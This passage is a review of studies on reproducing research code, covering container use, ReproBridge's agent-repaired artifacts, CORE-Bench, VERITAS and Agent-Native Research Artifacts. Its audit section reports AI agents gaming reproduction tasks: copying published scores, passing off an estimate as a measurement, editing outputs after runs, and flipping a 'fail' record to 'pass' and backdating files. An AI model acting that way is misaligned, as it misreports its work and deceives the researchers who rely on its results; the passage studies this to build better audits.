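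Authors who document everything have probably also tested their artifacts more carefully, so documentation may not fully explain the better results. The outside evaluators' comparison is fairer because they ran the same 20 artifacts twice, first with the original instructions and then with the team's notes and patches. They judged the team's instructions better for 12 artifacts and the same for eight. Eleven of the team's 12 patches worked. Better notes and small repairs can therefore help with some existing artifacts, though the sample is small and the team knew what had gone wrong when it wrote them.

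The team also compared artifacts that included a container or virtual machine with those that offered only source code.

| | With a container | Source code only |
|---|---|---|
| Ran | 67.47% | 31% |
| Reproduced the results | 52.17% | 33.25% |

If these figures are right, a container roughly doubles the chance that an artifact runs, but the paper does not make clear which counts they come from. It mentions 34 artifacts with both a container and source code. If 23 of the 34 ran, the rate would be 67.65%, close to the printed figure, and if 12 of those 23 reproduced the results, the rate would be exactly 52.17%. But only 40 artifacts ran fully and 14 reproduced their results, so 17 of the other 66 would have run (26%, not 31%) and two of those 17 would have reproduced their results (12%, not 33.25%).

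Other readings fit no better. For totals of 100 or fewer, only 56 of 83 gives 67.47%, which is more artifacts than ran fully in the whole study, and no count gives 33.25%. The paper also reports that 75% of the containerised artifacts needed no changes. This can't refer to 23 working containers, because only 13 working artifacts of any kind needed no changes. The team's public *Replication package* (2026) is meant to hold a record of every attempt, so another researcher could recount them.

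Artifacts with containers probably did succeed more often in this sample, since the reading that fits best gives an even wider gap than the printed one. But the containers may not have caused all of the gap. Careful authors may be more likely both to build a container and to write complete instructions and test their work. Age may matter too, because all four artifacts from 2015 and 2016 failed, and few researchers used Docker then. The study didn't adjust for either factor. A few artifacts with missing files ran only because the authors had also supplied a Docker image, which is some direct evidence that containers help.

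Muttakin and colleagues also report that they could not recover 57.14% of the containerised artifacts that failed, because they lacked access to something they needed or could not see how the authors had configured the container. That percentage matches four out of seven, so it may be based on very few artifacts. The team gives no comparable figure for source code, so its data do not show that containers are harder to repair, though this is plausible because images are awkward to change. The team recommends publishing the container and the source code together.

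### Badged artifacts that failed

Two of the paper's examples are artifacts that ICSE had endorsed. One, from a 2023 paper on fuzzing (finding bugs by feeding a program unusual input), had ACM's badges for being available and reusable. In May 2024 a user reported two errors in it. One appeared each time the tool had found its first crash. The other appeared only after the tool had been running for a while, so a reviewer who ran a short test could easily have missed it. The second artifact, also a fuzzing tool, was unusable as released, according to one user, who suspected that the authors had never uploaded their latest changes.

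Both are individual complaints, so they don't show how often badged artifacts fail. *Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (2025) looked for warning signs in 63 papers with badges. Problems with software versions affected 41.7% of the badged papers from 2024 and half of those from 2025.

Angermeir and colleagues expected badges to be a useful guide, so when they could not find enough usable artifacts among the ICSE papers on language models, they added seven papers with badges from another conference, ASE. Most of the papers that looked complete at first still turned out to be unfit for a re-run.

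### Why 86% and 25% can both be right

Gundersen's team reproduced six of seven papers with code and data, at least in part. Arvan's team got results from two of eight papers with code. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.04 for this difference, so chance is an unlikely explanation, though the samples are too small to rule it out. The two teams also studied different papers, put in different amounts of work and defined success differently.

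Arvan's team counted any result as a success, a more lenient definition than Gundersen's, so the difference in definitions can't explain why Arvan's rate is lower. By Arvan's definition, all seven papers with code that Gundersen's team tried to replicate would have succeeded, since the team completed at least one experiment in each. The definition of success can still change a rate a great deal. In the ICSE study, 51 of the 100 artifacts gave some output, 30 matched the paper at least in part and 14 matched it fully, so the success rate is 51%, 30% or 14% depending on the definition.

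The amount of work each team did probably explains more of the difference in their results. Gundersen's team had up to 40 hours per paper and wrote missing code itself. Arvan's team treated work beyond a fixed limit as reimplementation, which its study did not cover. Arvan's team had to give up on ValNorm, which was released without experiment scripts, while Gundersen's team reproduced four of the five papers that had code for the method but not for the experiments.

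Collberg and Proebsting (2016) tried to build the software behind computer systems papers. They succeeded for 32% of the papers within half an hour, and for 48% when they allowed more time. Gundersen and colleagues cite the lower figure, and Coakley and colleagues cite the higher one.

The teams also chose their papers differently. Arvan's team picked its eight at random, whereas Gundersen's seven were among the most cited AI papers of their time. One of the seven introduced XGBoost, a program for making predictions from tables of data. It is still popular, so its developers had good reason to keep it working. Gundersen's team also excluded eight papers because their data was unobtainable. Arvan's team counted a paper as a failure when a file of word embeddings it needed had vanished from the web. If Gundersen's team had counted its excluded papers as failures too, its overall success rate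 would have been 11 of 30 (37%) instead of 50%.

A much larger study suggests that rates for ordinary papers are closer to Arvan's. *Get in Researchers; We're Measuring Reproducibility* (2023) examined machine learning papers from leading security conferences. According to *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs* (2026), Olszewski, Lu and colleagues spent more than eight person-years on 744 papers from 2013 to 2022 and found artifacts for 298. They got 46% of the artifacts to run, and 20% of the repositories they tested gave the published results.

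| Study | Papers or artifacts | Effort | What counted as success | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gundersen and colleagues | 7 highly cited AI papers with code and data | Up to 40 hours each | At least one experiment matched | 86% |
| Arvan and colleagues | 8 random language-processing papers with code | A fixed limit | Any result | 25% |
| Muttakin and colleagues | 100 random software engineering artifacts | 6.5 hours each on average | All results matched | 14% |
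| Olszewski and colleagues | Security papers that used machine learning and had artifacts | Over eight person-years in total | Published results | 20% |

The lower rates are a better guide than 86% for a recent paper chosen at random, because three of the four studies did not select papers for their fame. Results also depend on the subject. Arvan and colleagues cite a study by Wieling and others (2018) that ran the released code of ten computational linguistics papers and got close to the published results for six. None of these studies compared ordinary and repackaged releases of the same experiments, so we can't tell from their rates how much packaging helps.

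## ReproBridge and other tests of repaired artifacts

In November 2026, Wang and colleagues tested ReproBridge, a procedure in which AI agents repair and package released code. The agents repaired the code behind 36 ICML 2026 papers. Averaged over four models, other agents then reproduced 76.4% of the papers' scores with the original code and 92.6% with the repaired code.

### How agents build a repaired artifact

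ReproBridge starts with a paper, its raw code and a list of scores to reproduce. People designed the procedure, but in the main experiment Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, did all the work in six steps:

1. Read the paper and code, match each score to its place in the results tables, and list missing files and unclear details.
2. Write down the data, settings, measure and method of averaging for each score, and choose a reading of every unclear detail.
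3. Build a working software environment, record the exact versions, and write scripts that fetch the data and checkpoints.
4. Run the experiments, link every score to an output file, and record each repair and failure.
5. Write a guide from these records.
6. Assemble the package and test it from a clean start, including one inexpensive real run.

Separate sessions review the plan, the runs and the finished package, and send problems back to the step that caused them. The agents have to write the plan before the runs because the paper includes the published scores, and an agent could otherwise try one interpretation of the paper after another until a score happened to match.

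The finished package, which the team calls a refined reproducible artifact, has four parts.

| Part | Contents | What it might hold for the digit project |
|---|---|---|
| Repaired code | The authors' code with bugs fixed and missing pieces added | A data loader that no longer mixes up labels |
| Environment setup | A Dockerfile, exact versions, and installation and download scripts | Python 3.11, PyTorch 2.1.0 and a script that fetches MNIST |
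| Launchers | Scripts that run each experiment and extract its score | A command that trains the convolutional network and prints its error rate |
| Guide | Instructions, the reason for each choice and a record of changes | A note that the published error rate is an average over five seeds |

The guides record 932 unclear or unspecified details, about 26 per paper. For each one, a guide gives the choice the agents made, their reason and the scores it affects.

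These artifacts are executable but not self-contained, because their scripts download the data and checkpoints from elsewhere. They will stop working if those files disappear, and the team tested them too soon to observe any decay.

### Repairs that changed the scores

The code for *Effective Model Pruning* expected a separate folder for each class of image. TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, keeps its validation images in one folder and their labels in a text file, so the code gave every validation image the same label and ran without an error. The resulting loss of 8.898 was a warning sign, since a model that gave all 200 classes equal probability would have a loss of 5.3 (the natural logarithm of 200).

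ReproBridge's script sorts the images into 200 folders, counts the classes and images, and saves a receipt. The launcher won't start without the receipt, so a later user can't skip this step by accident.

In *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts*, the problem was missing information rather than a bug. The model learns several formulas and scores each by its tree-edit distance from the correct formula, the number of changes needed to turn one into the other. The paper doesn't explain how to combine the distances, and the release has no script that produces the table. With the raw code, Claude Sonnet 5 added four distances and reported 60 for one entry and 188 for another. ReproBridge used the average, wrote the missing script and explained the choice in the guide. A new Sonnet 5 session then reported 15 and 47, and reproduced all 22 of the paper's scores, up from 17 with the raw code.

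The release for SCIQL, a method for training agents to act in a chosen style, also did not explain how to compute the published table, which averages over six criteria and five seeds, from the program's output. Claude Sonnet 4.6, working from raw code, used one criterion, one seed and the wrong column of the output, and got 19.70 where the paper reports 58.6. With the artifact it got 55.66, close enough to count as a match. According to the guide, the original code can also finish normally and write a plausible results file without loading any training data, because it skips files that refer to an old package name. The new launcher stops if it finds fewer than 1,000 training episodes.

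Some repairs were closer to reimplementation. FlashOptim released its memory-saving training method but not the program that trains and tests the language model GPT-2 with it. ReproBridge's agents added 6,346 lines of code to run the missing experiments. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash ran none of the 18 GPT-2 tasks with the raw code and reproduced all 18 with the artifact. That result supports the method more than the release, since much of the code that produced the scores was new.

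A container image of the released code would have preserved the same wrong labels, missing scripts and unexplained averages. Wang and colleagues had agents review a sample of the tasks that failed with the raw code but succeeded with the artifact, to estimate why the artifact had helped. Compatible software accounted for 11% of these recoveries, and access to data and checkpoints for 10%. Clearer settings and reporting rules accounted for 26%, and replacing improper shortcuts with real measurements for 27%. These shares are rough because agents assigned the reasons and each case got only one main reason.

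### Success rates for four models

To test the artifacts, the team started a fresh session for every combination of model and paper. The agent got the paper, a list of tasks and either the raw code or the repaired artifact, and was not supposed to look at the other version of the code. Each task was to reproduce one score the paper reported for its own method. Agents had 24 hours and eight H100 GPUs per paper. A task succeeded if the new score fell inside the 95% interval from five human runs and an audit did not find that the agent had obtained it improperly.

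The table shows averages over three complete rounds of the 1,029 tasks.

| Model | Raw code | Repaired artifact | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 67.6% | 90.8% | 23.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.3% | 91.6% | 19.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 76.5% | 93.3% | 16.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 89.2% | 94.7% | 5.5 |
| Average | 76.4% | 92.6% | 16.2 |

The gap between the best and worst model shrank from 21.6 points to 3.9. The artifacts removed about 70% of the failures of the three weaker models but only half of Opus 5's. This may be partly because Opus 5 could already work out many missing details on its own. If so, the gain will probably shrink further as models improve.

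Opus 5 also built the artifacts, which could have favored Claude models, but Gemini gained the most. This suggests that the artifacts contain information any capable agent can use.

The results do not depend on a few papers with many tasks. When the team gave all 36 papers equal weight, the gains ranged from 6.7 to 20.7 points. Even for Opus 5, the artifact raised the success rate on 16 papers and lowered it on five. By a sign test, a split at least this uneven would occur about 3% of the time if the artifact made no difference. Under the stricter 80% interval, the gains were larger, ranging from 10.3 to 39.1 points. That interval lowered Gemini's success rate by about 20 points with raw code but only four with the artifacts.

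The success rates apply only to a favourable selection of scores, the 1,029 that the team's five human replicators had been able to match. The team left out the other 434, including 186 that the replicators could not compute because of missing files, dependencies or bugs. If all 434 had failed, the average success rates would have been about 54% with raw code and 65% with the artifacts. This selection also helps explain why agents did so much better with raw code than the human teams that tried ordinary releases. The test can't show whether ReproBridge would make the 186 scores computable, although repairs might be most valuable for them.

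### How the audit affects the gain

Agents can get the right number the wrong way, for example by copying it from the paper. The audit looked for five kinds of violation:

- copying a score without measuring it
- replacing the measuring program with a different one
- altering a number that goes into the calculation
- choosing which result to report after seeing the values
- computing the wrong statistic

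The main auditor was Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running GPT-5.6 Sol. One session searched the code and logs for violations, and another tried to refute each accusation. The audit invalidated a score only if the evidence pointed to a specific place, the violation had a real effect on the measurement, and the refutation failed.

In one case, an agent had to time one pass of a network through its training data. It timed a run on part of the data at 32.5 seconds, then reported an estimate of 206 seconds for the full dataset as a measurement. It also edited the output files after the program had ended. The agent was using a repaired artifact, so good instructions do not rule out this behaviour. In another case, the scores were real, but the agent had changed an entry in its own checking record from "fail" to "pass" and backdated the files.

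Violations were much more common with raw code. Codex rejected 173 of Gemini's 869 matching scores with raw code and six of 938 with the artifacts. This may be because agents with a working measuring script have less need to invent substitutes, as agents in Matter's experiments often did when they had no legitimate way to get the software they needed.

The measured benefit of the artifacts therefore depends heavily on how strict the audit is. The table below combines the first-round counts that Wang and colleagues report for all four models.

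| Rule | Raw code | Repaired artifact | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score inside the interval, no audit | 84.4% | 93.8% | 9.4 |
| Audit by Claude | 80.4% | 93.5% | 13.1 |
| Audit by Codex | 76.4% | 92.8% | 16.4 |

About 40% of the headline gain comes from scores that looked right but that Codex judged invalid. To check the auditors, Codex and Claude, two people reviewed 818 results from eight randomly chosen papers. They found 39 invalid results, 33 of them from raw code. Codex had caught 31 of the 39 and Claude 24, and each had wrongly flagged four of the 779 valid results. Codex was therefore the more accurate auditor. Seven of its eight misses involved raw code, so the true gain may be slightly larger than its judgments imply.

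The Claude auditor ran on Opus 5, one of the four models it was checking. It found nothing wrong with any of Opus 5's matching scores, while Codex rejected 53 of them. Opus 5 may be lenient towards its own work, but Claude also found far fewer violations than Codex in the other models' runs.

### Which parts of the artifact matter

The team also ran Sonnet 5 on 287 tasks from 12 randomly chosen papers, removing one part of the artifact at a time. Each time, the team deleted descriptions of the removed part elsewhere in the package so that the agent could not easily rebuild that part from the instructions.

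| What the agent received | Success rate | Tasks lost compared with the full artifact |
|---|---|---|
| Full artifact | 93.0% | 0 |
| No launchers | 89.9% | 9 (3.1 points) |
| No guide | 89.2% | 11 (3.8 points) |
| No environment setup | 88.5% | 13 (4.5 points) |
| Original code instead of repaired code | 87.8% | 15 (5.2 points) |
| Leftover files from an earlier attempt | 81.2% | 34 (11.8 points) |
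| Raw code | 73.9% | 55 (19.1 points) |

The ranking of the four parts is uncertain because only six tasks separate the most useful from the least useful, and the team ran each condition once. Sonnet 5's results with full artifacts had a standard deviation of 1.4 points between rounds, so another run could easily change the order.

The differences from raw code are clearer. Agents with any three of the four parts scored at least 13.9 points higher than agents with raw code, because the parts partly make up for one another. For example, an agent without the prepared environment for WBMM, a method for speeding up image networks, had to find compatible versions of Python, PyTorch and the GPU libraries and compile one library from source. It produced measurements for all 58 tasks, but repeated work that ReproBridge had already done.

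The leftover files came from an attempt by Opus 5 to work directly from the raw code. The team kept the attempt's code, scripts and logs, removed the results and gave the folder to Sonnet 5. That alone raised the success rate by 7.3 points, so someone who has reproduced a paper can help the next person by publishing their working folder, even without tidying it up. The full artifact added another 11.8 points, but it came from a separate run with a different procedure, so the extra gain could be due to better organisation, better repairs or both.

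### Repairs that made things worse

Across the four models in the first round, 813 tasks that had failed with raw code succeeded with the artifact, while 136 that had succeeded with raw code failed with the artifact. Of these 136 failures, 84 produced a score outside the interval, 31 ran out of time or resources, 11 failed the audit and 10 did not run.

AuxiliaryMCMC, a method that estimates quantities by taking a long random walk, accounted for 50 of the reversals. Opus 5 reproduced 18 of the method's 19 scores with raw code and none with the artifact. With the artifact, Opus 5 planned 100 rounds at each of three settings but ran short of time and completed 55 per setting, so Codex rejected the scores that depended on those rounds. One random walk also got stuck and produced an undefined value, which made three averages undefined. Opus 5 declined to redo only the failed walk because that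 would have meant choosing runs by their outcome. The raw-code attempt had also cut some of its rounds short, so the artifact does not fully explain the difference between the two attempts.

LiME, a method for training one model on several tasks, accounted for 14 reversals, 13 of them because of limited time or resources. In one attempt, Sonnet 5 prepared the data and software in 83 minutes, but training and testing each version of the model would have taken between 7 and 92 hours, and the limit for the whole paper was 24 hours.

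An artifact can also pass on its builder's mistakes. If several agents start from the same artifact, they may all inherit one misreading of the paper and agree with one another. If they started from raw code instead, they might misread the paper in different ways, and comparing their scores would show that something is unclear.

ReproBridge's rule of following the paper whenever it disagrees with the code carries a similar risk, because some of the failures that occurred with both versions came from typos in the papers. Agents recorded 238 contradictions between paper and code, including 41 about hyperparameters, 41 about the quantity that training minimises and 40 about data. In one case, the code squared a distance that the paper did not, which changes how strongly training corrects large errors.

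The agents found these contradictions by reading the files without running them. *ReproRepo* (2026) tested agents in a similar way, asking them to predict the obstacles that people had reported on GitHub. Those agents raised few false alarms and found at least some of the reported obstacles for most papers, but they often identified the right area of the code without finding the exact fault. The 238 findings are therefore probably more useful as a list of places for authors to check than as a count of errors.

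### The cost of building and reusing artifacts

Building the 36 artifacts cost $5,026 in model usage fees, or $139.61 per paper. The agents that reused them spent 16.8% to 23.7% less, depending on the model, and reached their first scored run after a median of 16 to 32 minutes instead of 30 to 54.

The number of rounds needed to recover the building cost is:

```
rounds = cost of building / saving per round
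```

One round of attempts at all 36 papers with Sonnet 5 costs $1,726 from raw code and $1,317 from the artifacts, a saving of $409. The total savings therefore exceed the artifacts' $5,026 cost in the 13th round.

| Model | Raw code, per round | Repaired artifact, per round | Saving | Rounds to recover the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $3,165 | $2,512 | $653 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $3,480 | $2,865 | $615 | 9 |
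| Claude Sonnet 5 | $1,726 | $1,317 | $409 | 13 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | $392 | $326 | $66 | 77 |

Wang and colleagues report figures for the three Claude models but not for Gemini, for which the same formula gives 77 rounds. With a cheap model, the artifact saves so little money per attempt that the savings may never cover its cost.

The calculation changes if the artifact lets a reader switch to a cheaper model. Gemini with the artifacts succeeded slightly more often than Opus 5 with raw code (90.8% versus 89.2%) and cost $326 per round, compared with $3,480. A reader who made that switch would recover the building cost in two rounds. The formula also leaves out the value of the extra successes.

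These figures exclude GPU time, auditing, maintenance and human review, and they assume prices stay the same. Few papers are likely to attract a dozen reproduction attempts, so savings on model fees alone would be unlikely to justify building an artifact for every paper. Building one makes more sense for methods that many later papers use as a baseline.

The team mainly intends ReproBridge for authors, who could run it before submitting a paper and correct any problems it finds. Authors can also settle details that a stranger's agent has to guess, such as whether to add or average the distances. Artisan, the agent described in *Automated Table Reproduction via Code Generation* (2026), can serve a similar purpose. It writes a script that regenerates a paper's table from the released code and data, and an automatic judge checks for scripts that just copy the printed results. If Artisan can't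 produce a working script, the authors have a reason to improve their package before anyone else tries it.

### CORE-Bench and the value of a ready-made environment

Two years before ReproBridge, Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) tested how much a packaged environment helps an agent in *CORE-Bench*. They took 90 papers in computer science, social science and medicine that came with Code Ocean capsules and asked agents questions about the results, such as a model's test accuracy, at three levels of difficulty. A task counted as solved only if the agent answered every question about the paper correctly. The table shows how the team's own agent, CORE-Agent, did on the 45 test papers.

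| Level | What the agent received | What it had to do | With GPT-4o | With GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | The output of a successful run | Find the answers | 60.00% | 44.44% |
| Medium | A Dockerfile and instructions | Run the container, then find the answers | 57.78% | 32.59% |
| Hard | The code, data and a README file | Install the software, work out the command, run it and find the answers | 21.48% | 16.30% |

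With GPT-4o, agents succeeded almost as often when they had to run the container as when they could read finished output, but success fell by 36 points without the Dockerfile. Agents at the hard level often tried repeatedly to install the same library until they reached the $4-per-task spending limit. Some of the drop has other causes. These agents also had to work out which command to run, and the team gave CORE-Agent different hints at each level.

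The choice of capsules also favours the container, because Siegel and colleagues included only papers whose code they could run themselves in under 45 minutes with a fairly simple command. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) criticises this as a bias towards projects that already work. The team chose these papers deliberately, since the benchmark tests whether agents can run the code and so needs code that runs.

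Newer agents can largely manage without a Dockerfile. In December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 78% of the hard tasks, or 95% after the benchmark's maintainers corrected the grading, according to their announcement, *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) released a corrected version with 39 tasks in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*. The best agent solved all of them and several others solved 38, still without a Dockerfile. Providing the environment had raised GPT-4o's score by 36 points, but it could raise these agents' scores by at most a few points.

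Agents have not become equally good at every part of a reproduction. *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Findings in Computational Materials Science?* (2026) had agents judge whether results supported a paper's claim. Even when given finished output, they succeeded in only 36% to 45% of cases. In CORE-Bench, agents report particular numbers or labels from the output, which is a much simpler task.

Nadgir and colleagues also found in their logs that agents succeeded in 95.2% of runs in which they fixed the cause of a problem in the authors' code, compared with 67.8% of runs in which they rewrote the program from scratch. The gap was almost the same (96% against 68%) on the 26 tasks where some runs used each approach, which suggests that it doesn't arise only because agents rewrite programs when a task is hard. This is some evidence for giving the next replicator a repaired copy of the original program,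 as ReproBridge does.

### ReproBridge and VERITAS on the same 45 papers

VERITAS is another tool that produces repaired code. It takes a paper, its code or both, lists the paper's claims, runs the experiments and checks each claim against the results. Liu, Tjiaranata and Tan (2026) tested it on 65 papers, and it did better than two set-ups of the Claude Code agent. Its output includes the repaired code, a log that rates the severity of every fix, and a score for how well the paper held up. Unlike ReproBridge, it is mainly for judging papers, and the repaired code is a by-product.

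Wang and colleagues compared the two kinds of repaired package on the hard level of CORE-Bench. Sonnet 5 prepared both, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, tried to solve the tasks.

| What Sonnet 4.5 received | Tasks solved (of 45) | Median time | Model fees per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw code | 28 (62.2%) | 33.0 minutes | $8.43 |
| VERITAS's repaired code and log | 31 (68.9%) | 24.5 minutes | $6.78 |
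| ReproBridge's artifact | 33 (73.3%) | 14.4 minutes | $4.34 |

The result for raw code matches Sonnet 4.5's 62.22% on the public *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard, so the baseline was not unusually weak. But ReproBridge's success count differs from raw code's by only five tasks and from VERITAS's by only two. Even if ReproBridge's artifact had helped on five tasks and hurt on none, an exact test of the gap with raw code would give a p-value of about 0.06.

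The team used the original 45 tasks. Nadgir and colleagues found 15 errors in them, such as wrong reference answers, and 20 tasks with shortcuts that let an agent find the answer without running the experiment. One task was impossible because it needed a dataset from a web address that no longer worked. The original grading could also reject a correct answer over a tiny rounding difference because it had no minimum margin, whereas ReproBridge's own tests allowed at least 1%.

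The time savings are more convincing, since the median session took less than half as long with ReproBridge's artifact as with raw code. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) reports 64.4% success for another format, the Agent-Native Research Artifact, but it used different tasks and a different scoring method, so the rates are not comparable.

### Reuse by people

All of these tests measured how well agents reuse a package. Wang and colleagues expect the launchers and guides to help people too, but leave testing this to future studies. People might gain more than agents because they are slower at searching thousands of lines of code, or less because a 12-section guide takes time to read.

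The closest evidence comes from an experiment by Nadgir and colleagues in which people tried to reproduce papers with and without an agent's help. Five of the study's authors, all with master's degrees in data science, worked on 20 papers in machine learning and social science. Each paper had one target result and a three-hour limit. The team randomly assigned 25 attempts to be made alone and 25 with Codex running GPT-5.4.

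People working alone took 2.11 times as long as people working with an agent. The true ratio is probably higher, since five of the 25 attempts without an agent reached the time limit and none of the attempts with one did. In 19 of the 25 attempts with an agent, the agent did everything after a person started it. Participants said the agent helped set up the software in all 25 attempts and run the code in 23.

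The team did not check whether the reproduced results were correct, so the experiment measures only speed. The participants had designed the study themselves and knew when they were working with an agent. None of them started with a repaired artifact. A study that also gave some participants a finished package could show how much of the saved time comes from the agent and how much a package could save without an agent.

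## The Agent-Native Research Artifact

ReproBridge repairs the package that accompanies a paper. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (Jiachen Liu and colleagues, April 2026, revised in May) proposes replacing the paper itself with an Agent-Native Research Artifact (ARA), a folder of structured notes, code and results that an AI agent can search and act on. The folder would be the official record of a study, and an agent would write a readable paper from it whenever a person asked for one.

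### What papers leave out

Liu's team argues that turning months of research into a paper loses two kinds of information. Authors leave out failed experiments because they spoil the story, and they leave out practical details because reviewers can judge the work without them. The team calls these losses the Storytelling Tax and the Engineering Tax.

To measure the missing details, the team used PaperBench, OpenAI's benchmark of how well agents replicate machine learning papers from scratch. For each paper, experts wrote a rubric of small requirements, such as a particular learning rate or number of training steps. The rubrics for 23 papers contain 8,921 requirements. An AI model looked for each requirement in the paper's text and had to cite the passage that supported its judgment.

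| Kind of requirement | Number | Fully specified | Partly specified | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the code | 3,942 | 37.3% | 54.9% | 7.8% |
| Running the experiments | 4,355 | 50.5% | 47.9% | 1.6% |
| Analysing the results | 624 | 60.6% | 36.9% | 2.6% |
| All | 8,921 | 45.4% | 50.2% | 4.4% |

Papers rarely omit a requirement altogether and more often give only part of it, for example by naming a training method without its learning rate. Missing hyperparameters made up 26% of the gaps and vague descriptions 22%. In the median paper, 45.3% of the requirements were fully specified, so the overall figure does not depend on a few long rubrics.

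The 45.4% figure is based on the papers alone. Fifteen of the 23 papers also have public code, which may supply many of the missing details.

To study failed experiments, the team analysed logs of 24,008 agent runs from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI. Runs that never reached a task's reference score accounted for 59% of the text the agents processed and 90% of the money spent. The team accepts that such failures are a normal part of research, but an agent without a record of them has to repeat them.

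### Four layers in one folder

An ARA has four main folders, which the team calls layers.

| Folder | Contents | What it might hold for the digit project |
|---|---|---|
| `logic` | The problem, the claims, plans for testing them and practical tricks | The claim that the convolutional network misreads fewer digits, and what result would disprove it |
| `src` | Code, settings with reasons, and a list of software, hardware and seeds | Both networks and the learning rate |
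| `trace` | A branching record of questions, decisions, experiments and dead ends | A larger filter that made the error rate worse, and the lesson drawn from it |
| `evidence` | Exact results and logs | The error rate for every seed |

A short file at the top summarises the study and lists the other files, so an agent can decide whether the study is relevant before reading further. Labels link each claim to an experiment and each experiment to its results. The results are kept apart from the plans, in the `evidence` folder, which a tester can hide to stop an agent from copying the published numbers.

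If the contribution is a whole system, such as a set of GPU routines, the `src` folder holds the full code with an index. If the contribution is an algorithm, the folder holds only the core, often a tenth or a hundredth of the original code. The agent then writes the rest, such as the data loading, for whatever computer it has. Liu's team expects these small artifacts to become more useful as agents get better at writing the missing code.

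A core-only ARA lists software versions but does not include the software, so it is neither self-contained nor executable. Unlike a stored container image, it lets each agent choose new software. Agents that use it partly reimplement the work, so two agents may make different choices and get different scores.

The team considers an ARA sufficient if a "sufficiently capable" agent can use it alone to reproduce the core claims. That standard is hard to test, because anyone can blame a failure on the agent rather than the artifact.

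### Recording new work and converting old papers

Few researchers would fill in all these files by hand. The Live Research Manager, a set of plain-language instructions for a coding agent, is meant to do it for them. It stays silent while the researcher works with the agent. At the end of each session it goes through three steps:

1. It searches the conversation, outputs and code changes for important events.
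2. It sorts the events into types, such as a decision or a dead end, and records whether each idea came from the researcher or the agent.
3. It reviews observations that it could not sort earlier, and files those that the researcher now treats as settled.

If two observations contradict each other, the manager flags both and leaves the decision to the researcher. Liu's team used the manager to document its own project but did not test it in the experiments, which used only ARAs made from finished work. It also requires researchers to work with a coding agent throughout. Other developers have started to adopt the ARA format. *XScientist* (2026) describes an automated research system that uses ARAs with its own file layout to pass work from one run to the next.

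For older work, the ARA Compiler has an agent convert a paper, and any available code or logs, into the four folders. A program then checks the structure and reports errors for the agent to fix. None of 30 artifacts passed this check on the first attempt, but all passed within three rounds. The compiler cannot recover details missing from all its sources.

An ARA with the correct structure can still have incorrect contents. *From Prose to Properties* (He, Liu and Chen, 2026) presents ARATest, a tool that turns a claim into a fixed rule and checks it against the tables in an ARA. Jiachen Liu is an author of both papers. Of 243 claims in 33 ARAs, the tool could test 54. It produced a result for 40 of these, of which 32 agreed with the evidence and eight contradicted it.

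Four of the eight contradictions came from the conversion. In one ARA, the compiler had swapped the headings of two accuracy columns, which the structure check could not detect. In two others, it had turned cautious claims into strict ones, perhaps because agents using the format are supposed to remove hedges.

The other four came from the original work, and two of these were errors in published papers that the authors have since confirmed. One paper reports that its method trains a language model 8.4 times as fast as a rival, but the times in its table give about 8.7. The table doesn't include the 8.7 figure, so a reader would have to do the division to notice the discrepancy.

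### The three-level Seal

The Seal is a certificate that an ARA earns in up to three stages. At Level 1, a program checks in seconds that all required files and links exist. At Level 2, the Rigor Auditor, an AI agent, reads the ARA for a few minutes and scores it on six aspects, such as whether the evidence supports each claim. At Level 3, a coding agent runs small versions of the main experiments without seeing the published numbers. For the digit project, it might train both networks on a fraction of the images and check whether the convolutional one still performs better. Human reviewers would then judge only whether the work is important and new, whereas today's artifact committees run the code themselves.

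To test Level 2, Liu's team planted five errors in each of 23 ARAs.

| Planted error | Times caught (of 23) | Breaks a Level 1 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Claim that cites a nonexistent experiment | 23 | Yes |
| Claim with no statement of what would disprove it | 21 | Yes |
| Experiment attached to a nonexistent claim | 5 | Yes |
| Claim far broader than its evidence | 23 | No |
| Claim that recommends a recorded dead end | 23 | No |

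The auditor caught 95 of the 115 errors (83%). By the team's own specification, the Level 1 program should already reject three of the five kinds of error, so catching those is little evidence of what the auditor adds. The other two kinds need some judgement, and the auditor caught all 46 cases. The team reports no rate of false alarms on sound ARAs.

The auditor's grades were unreliable. In 17 of the 23 ARAs, it rounded the average score up to the acceptance threshold, although every ARA contained planted errors. The team concludes that AI models should list problems and leave the grade to a fixed formula.

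Fixed rules can also find problems with claims about numbers in a table. When He and colleagues planted 553 faults in tables from two papers, ARATest found all of them, while two AI judges found 342 and 319. However, someone first has to translate each claim into the right rule, and most of the 243 claims didn't fit any of the tool's rules.

### Answering questions from an ARA

Liu's team first tested how well an agent could answer questions about a study. For the 23 PaperBench papers, one agent got the ARA and another got the paper with any public code. The team added seven tasks from RE-Bench, METR's set of open-ended AI engineering problems. These tasks have no published papers, so an AI model wrote a paper-style description of each official solution to serve as the baseline. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 450 questions using each kind of material, and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the answers.

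| Questions about | Number | Paper and code | ARA | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts stated in PaperBench papers | 230 | 89.8% | 96.7% | 6.9 |
| Facts about RE-Bench solutions | 70 | 51.4% | 92.1% | 40.7 |
| Detailed settings in PaperBench experiments | 115 | 67.8% | 92.6% | 24.8 |
| Failed approaches to RE-Bench tasks | 35 | 15.7% | 81.4% | 65.7 |
| All | 450 | 72.4% | 93.7% | 21.3 |

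The 230 questions about facts stated in real papers are the fairest test of the format, since both agents had access to the answers. These questions contributed only about a sixth of the total gain. The baseline could hardly answer the questions about failed approaches, because the AI-written descriptions left failures out. The descriptions also omitted much technical detail, which explains the baseline's low score on facts about RE-Bench solutions.

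### Reproducing 15 papers

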